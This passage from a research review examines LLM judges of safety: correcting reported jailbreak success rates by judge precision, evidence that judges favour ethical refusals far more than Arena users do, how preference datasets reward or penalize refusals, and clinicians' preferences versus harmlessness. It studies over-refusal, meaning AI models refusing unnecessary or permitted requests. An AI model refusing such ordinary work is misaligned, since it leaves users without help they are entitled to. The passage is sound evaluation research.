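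To correct for this, the study multiplies the reported success rate by the judge's precision, meaning the share of flagged replies that people also rate as harmful. For example, if the reported rate is 80% and the precision is 25%, the corrected rate is 20%. In one comparison, the method with the highest reported success rate had the lowest corrected rate.

This correction can be too large when the judge flags several replies to the same request, because only one of them has to be harmful. With five flagged replies and a precision of 25%, the chance that at least one is harmful is 1 − 0.75^5, or 76%, if the errors are independent. The correction also can't account for harmful replies that the first judge missed, since people labelled only the replies it had flagged.

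Combining the classifiers didn't solve the problem. Their average score did not clearly track the human ratings, and on some requests they were almost unanimous but wrong. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's best jury did better partly because its members had different biases, whereas these classifiers seem to make many of the same mistakes.

### Are judges kinder to refusals than users are?

In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge about 50,000 pairs of answers that Chatbot Arena users had voted on. He separated ethical refusals, which cite harm or rules, from technical refusals, which cite a limitation such as a lack of current data. The table gives his win and tie rates, and the win rates with ties left out.

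| | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical refusals: wins | 8% | 31% | 27% |
| Ethical refusals: ties | 41% | 19% | 15% |
| Ethical refusals: wins, leaving out ties | 14% | 38% | 32% |
| Technical refusals: wins | 16% | 27% | 24% |
| Technical refusals: wins, leaving out ties | 26% | 31% | 27% |

Language-model judges gave ethical refusals more than three times as many wins as users did, partly because users declared many more ties. Leaving out ties nearly closes the gap for technical refusals, but a large gap remains for ethical ones.

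Some of that gap could come from pairs in which both models refused, if users called these a tie and the judges picked a winner. To account for this, Pasch ran a regression that controls for whether the opposing answer was a refusal. An ethical refusal then lowered an answer's chance of winning by 32 percentage points with users, 23 with Llama and 12 with GPT-4o. For technical refusals, GPT-4o's penalty matched that of users and Llama's was larger.

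Users' votes are a poor standard for safety. *EvalTree* (2025) examined Arena comparisons in which an automatic filter flagged only one of the two answers as toxic. Voters chose the flagged answer 51% of the time and the other 28%. Pasch's *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (2025), which also analyzed Arena votes, found that users disliked refusals less when the request was clearly sensitive or the refusal was detailed. Some of their dislike may therefore be a reasonable response to unnecessary or unhelpful refusals.

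Pasch suspects safety training taught the judges to favor ethical refusals, but says his study can't identify the cause. The judges might also have learned this preference from example refusals during instruction tuning.

### What preference data teach about refusals

Preference datasets differ in how often refusals are preferred. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) used an automatic method to find features that predict people's choices in seven datasets. In Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, complying with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered an answer's win rate by 14 percentage points. In the Arena data, refusing a request lowered it by 31 points, the largest effect in that dataset. Both figures are adjusted for length. In the data behind *Preference learning in shades of gray*, refusals barely distinguished chosen answers from rejected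 ones.

Training on ordinary Arena votes would therefore make a judge score refusals lower. Data collected for safety could have the opposite effect, as could the Skywork pairs that automatically label a refusal of a harmful request as the chosen answer. If a developer mixes these datasets, the judge is trained on conflicting preferences, and how it scores refusals may depend on how much of each dataset the developer includes.

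Movva and colleagues also ran the closest thing to a causal test. They relabelled harmful examples in the Arena data where votes had gone against refusals, which raised the safety score on RewardBench 2 by 37% without lowering overall performance. Preference labels can therefore change how a reward model treats unsafe answers. They did not test whether the relabelling would also affect an ordinary chat model prompted to act as a judge.

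### When experts prefer an answer that is no safer

Experts' preferences can also be an incomplete guide to safety. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, August 2026) analysed 26,804 choices that clinicians made between answers from 13 language models. For about 5,200 of these comparisons, the same clinician had also scored both answers on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy.

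Clinicians preferred the answer they scored as more harmless in 54.0% of comparisons and the one they scored as less harmless in 4.0%. When the scores differed, they therefore chose the safer answer about 93% of the time. In the remaining 42.0% of comparisons, the two answers had the same harmlessness score, so the clinicians' preferences carried no information about harmlessness.

Elhassan and colleagues also measured how well different features predicted the clinicians' choices, using a scale on which 0 means no better than chance and higher is better. Length, clarity and completeness together scored 0.588, slightly more than the 0.551 for harmlessness and accuracy. They call the first group surface features, but a missing warning can make a medical answer both incomplete and unsafe. All the features together scored 0.731, well below the sum of the two separate scores, so the two groups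 largely overlap.

Refusals and advice to seek further care had almost no predictive value, at 0.0002. Only a few per cent of answers were refusals, which may be why they mattered so little. The clinical results therefore don't contradict the finding that Arena users strongly dislike refusals.

The most preferred model, GPT-OSS 120B, received a failing score for harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 7.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the second most preferred. But clinicians did not test every model on the same cases, so GPT-OSS 120B may have failed more often partly because its cases were harder.

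This study used human raters and did not train a model on their choices, so any effect on judges is an inference. A reward model trained only on these choices would learn nothing directly about harmlessness from the 42% of comparisons in which both answers scored the same, but it could learn from them to reward length or clarity. If it also penalized hedges, as other reward models have, it might mark down a medical answer for including uncertainty that a patient needs to know.
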